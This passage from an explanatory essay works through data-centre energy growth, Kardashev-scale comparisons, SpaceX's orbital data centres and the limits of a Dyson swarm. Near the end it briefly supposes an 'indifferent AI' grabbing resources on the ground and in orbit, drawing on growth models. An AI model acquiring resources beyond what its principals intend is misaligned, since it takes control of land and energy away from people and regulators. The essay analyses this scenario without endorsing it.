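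| All of humanity's energy use in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 8.4 | 39 years | 8 years |
| All sunlight striking the Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 21.6 | 100 years | 22 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 52.6 | 243 years | 53 years |

Kardashev calculated that a civilisation growing at 1 per cent a year would take 3,200 years to use its star's whole output. Data centres are growing at a pace that would get there much sooner, but the last column is not a forecast. Even the recent growth of 15 per cent a year took a great deal of money and relied on existing power stations. Doubling every year for half a century would need something like the self-copying factories in the growth models. SpaceX's satellites aren't a step towards such factories, because people would build them all on Earth.

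An industry also can't get very far toward a Dyson swarm using orbits near the Earth. The highest satellites in the approved plan would fly about 1,000 km up. A shell that completely enclosed the Earth at that height would catch only a third more sunlight than the planet does, or about six parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and it would leave everyone on the ground in the dark. Data centres' power use would reach that level after 22 doublings and would need almost 31 more to match the Sun's full output. Capturing the rest of the Sun's light would require collectors in orbit around the Sun.

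The satellites would also free little room on the Earth. If data centres' power use keeps growing at 15 per cent a year, it will reach around 520 billion watts in 2040. Even if SpaceX launched every satellite on time and ran them all at peak power, data centres on the ground would still need 270 billion watts, five times what they used in 2025. The companies are building on the ground and in orbit at the same time, as an indifferent AI would too, judging by the growth models.

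The people running AI companies want more computing power because customers pay for it, so the expansion could begin even if no AI desired resources. An obedient AI that took over the work and kept carrying out its owners' plans would eventually reach the same limits of heat and land. But voters and regulators could still refuse permission to build, as some American communities already have.
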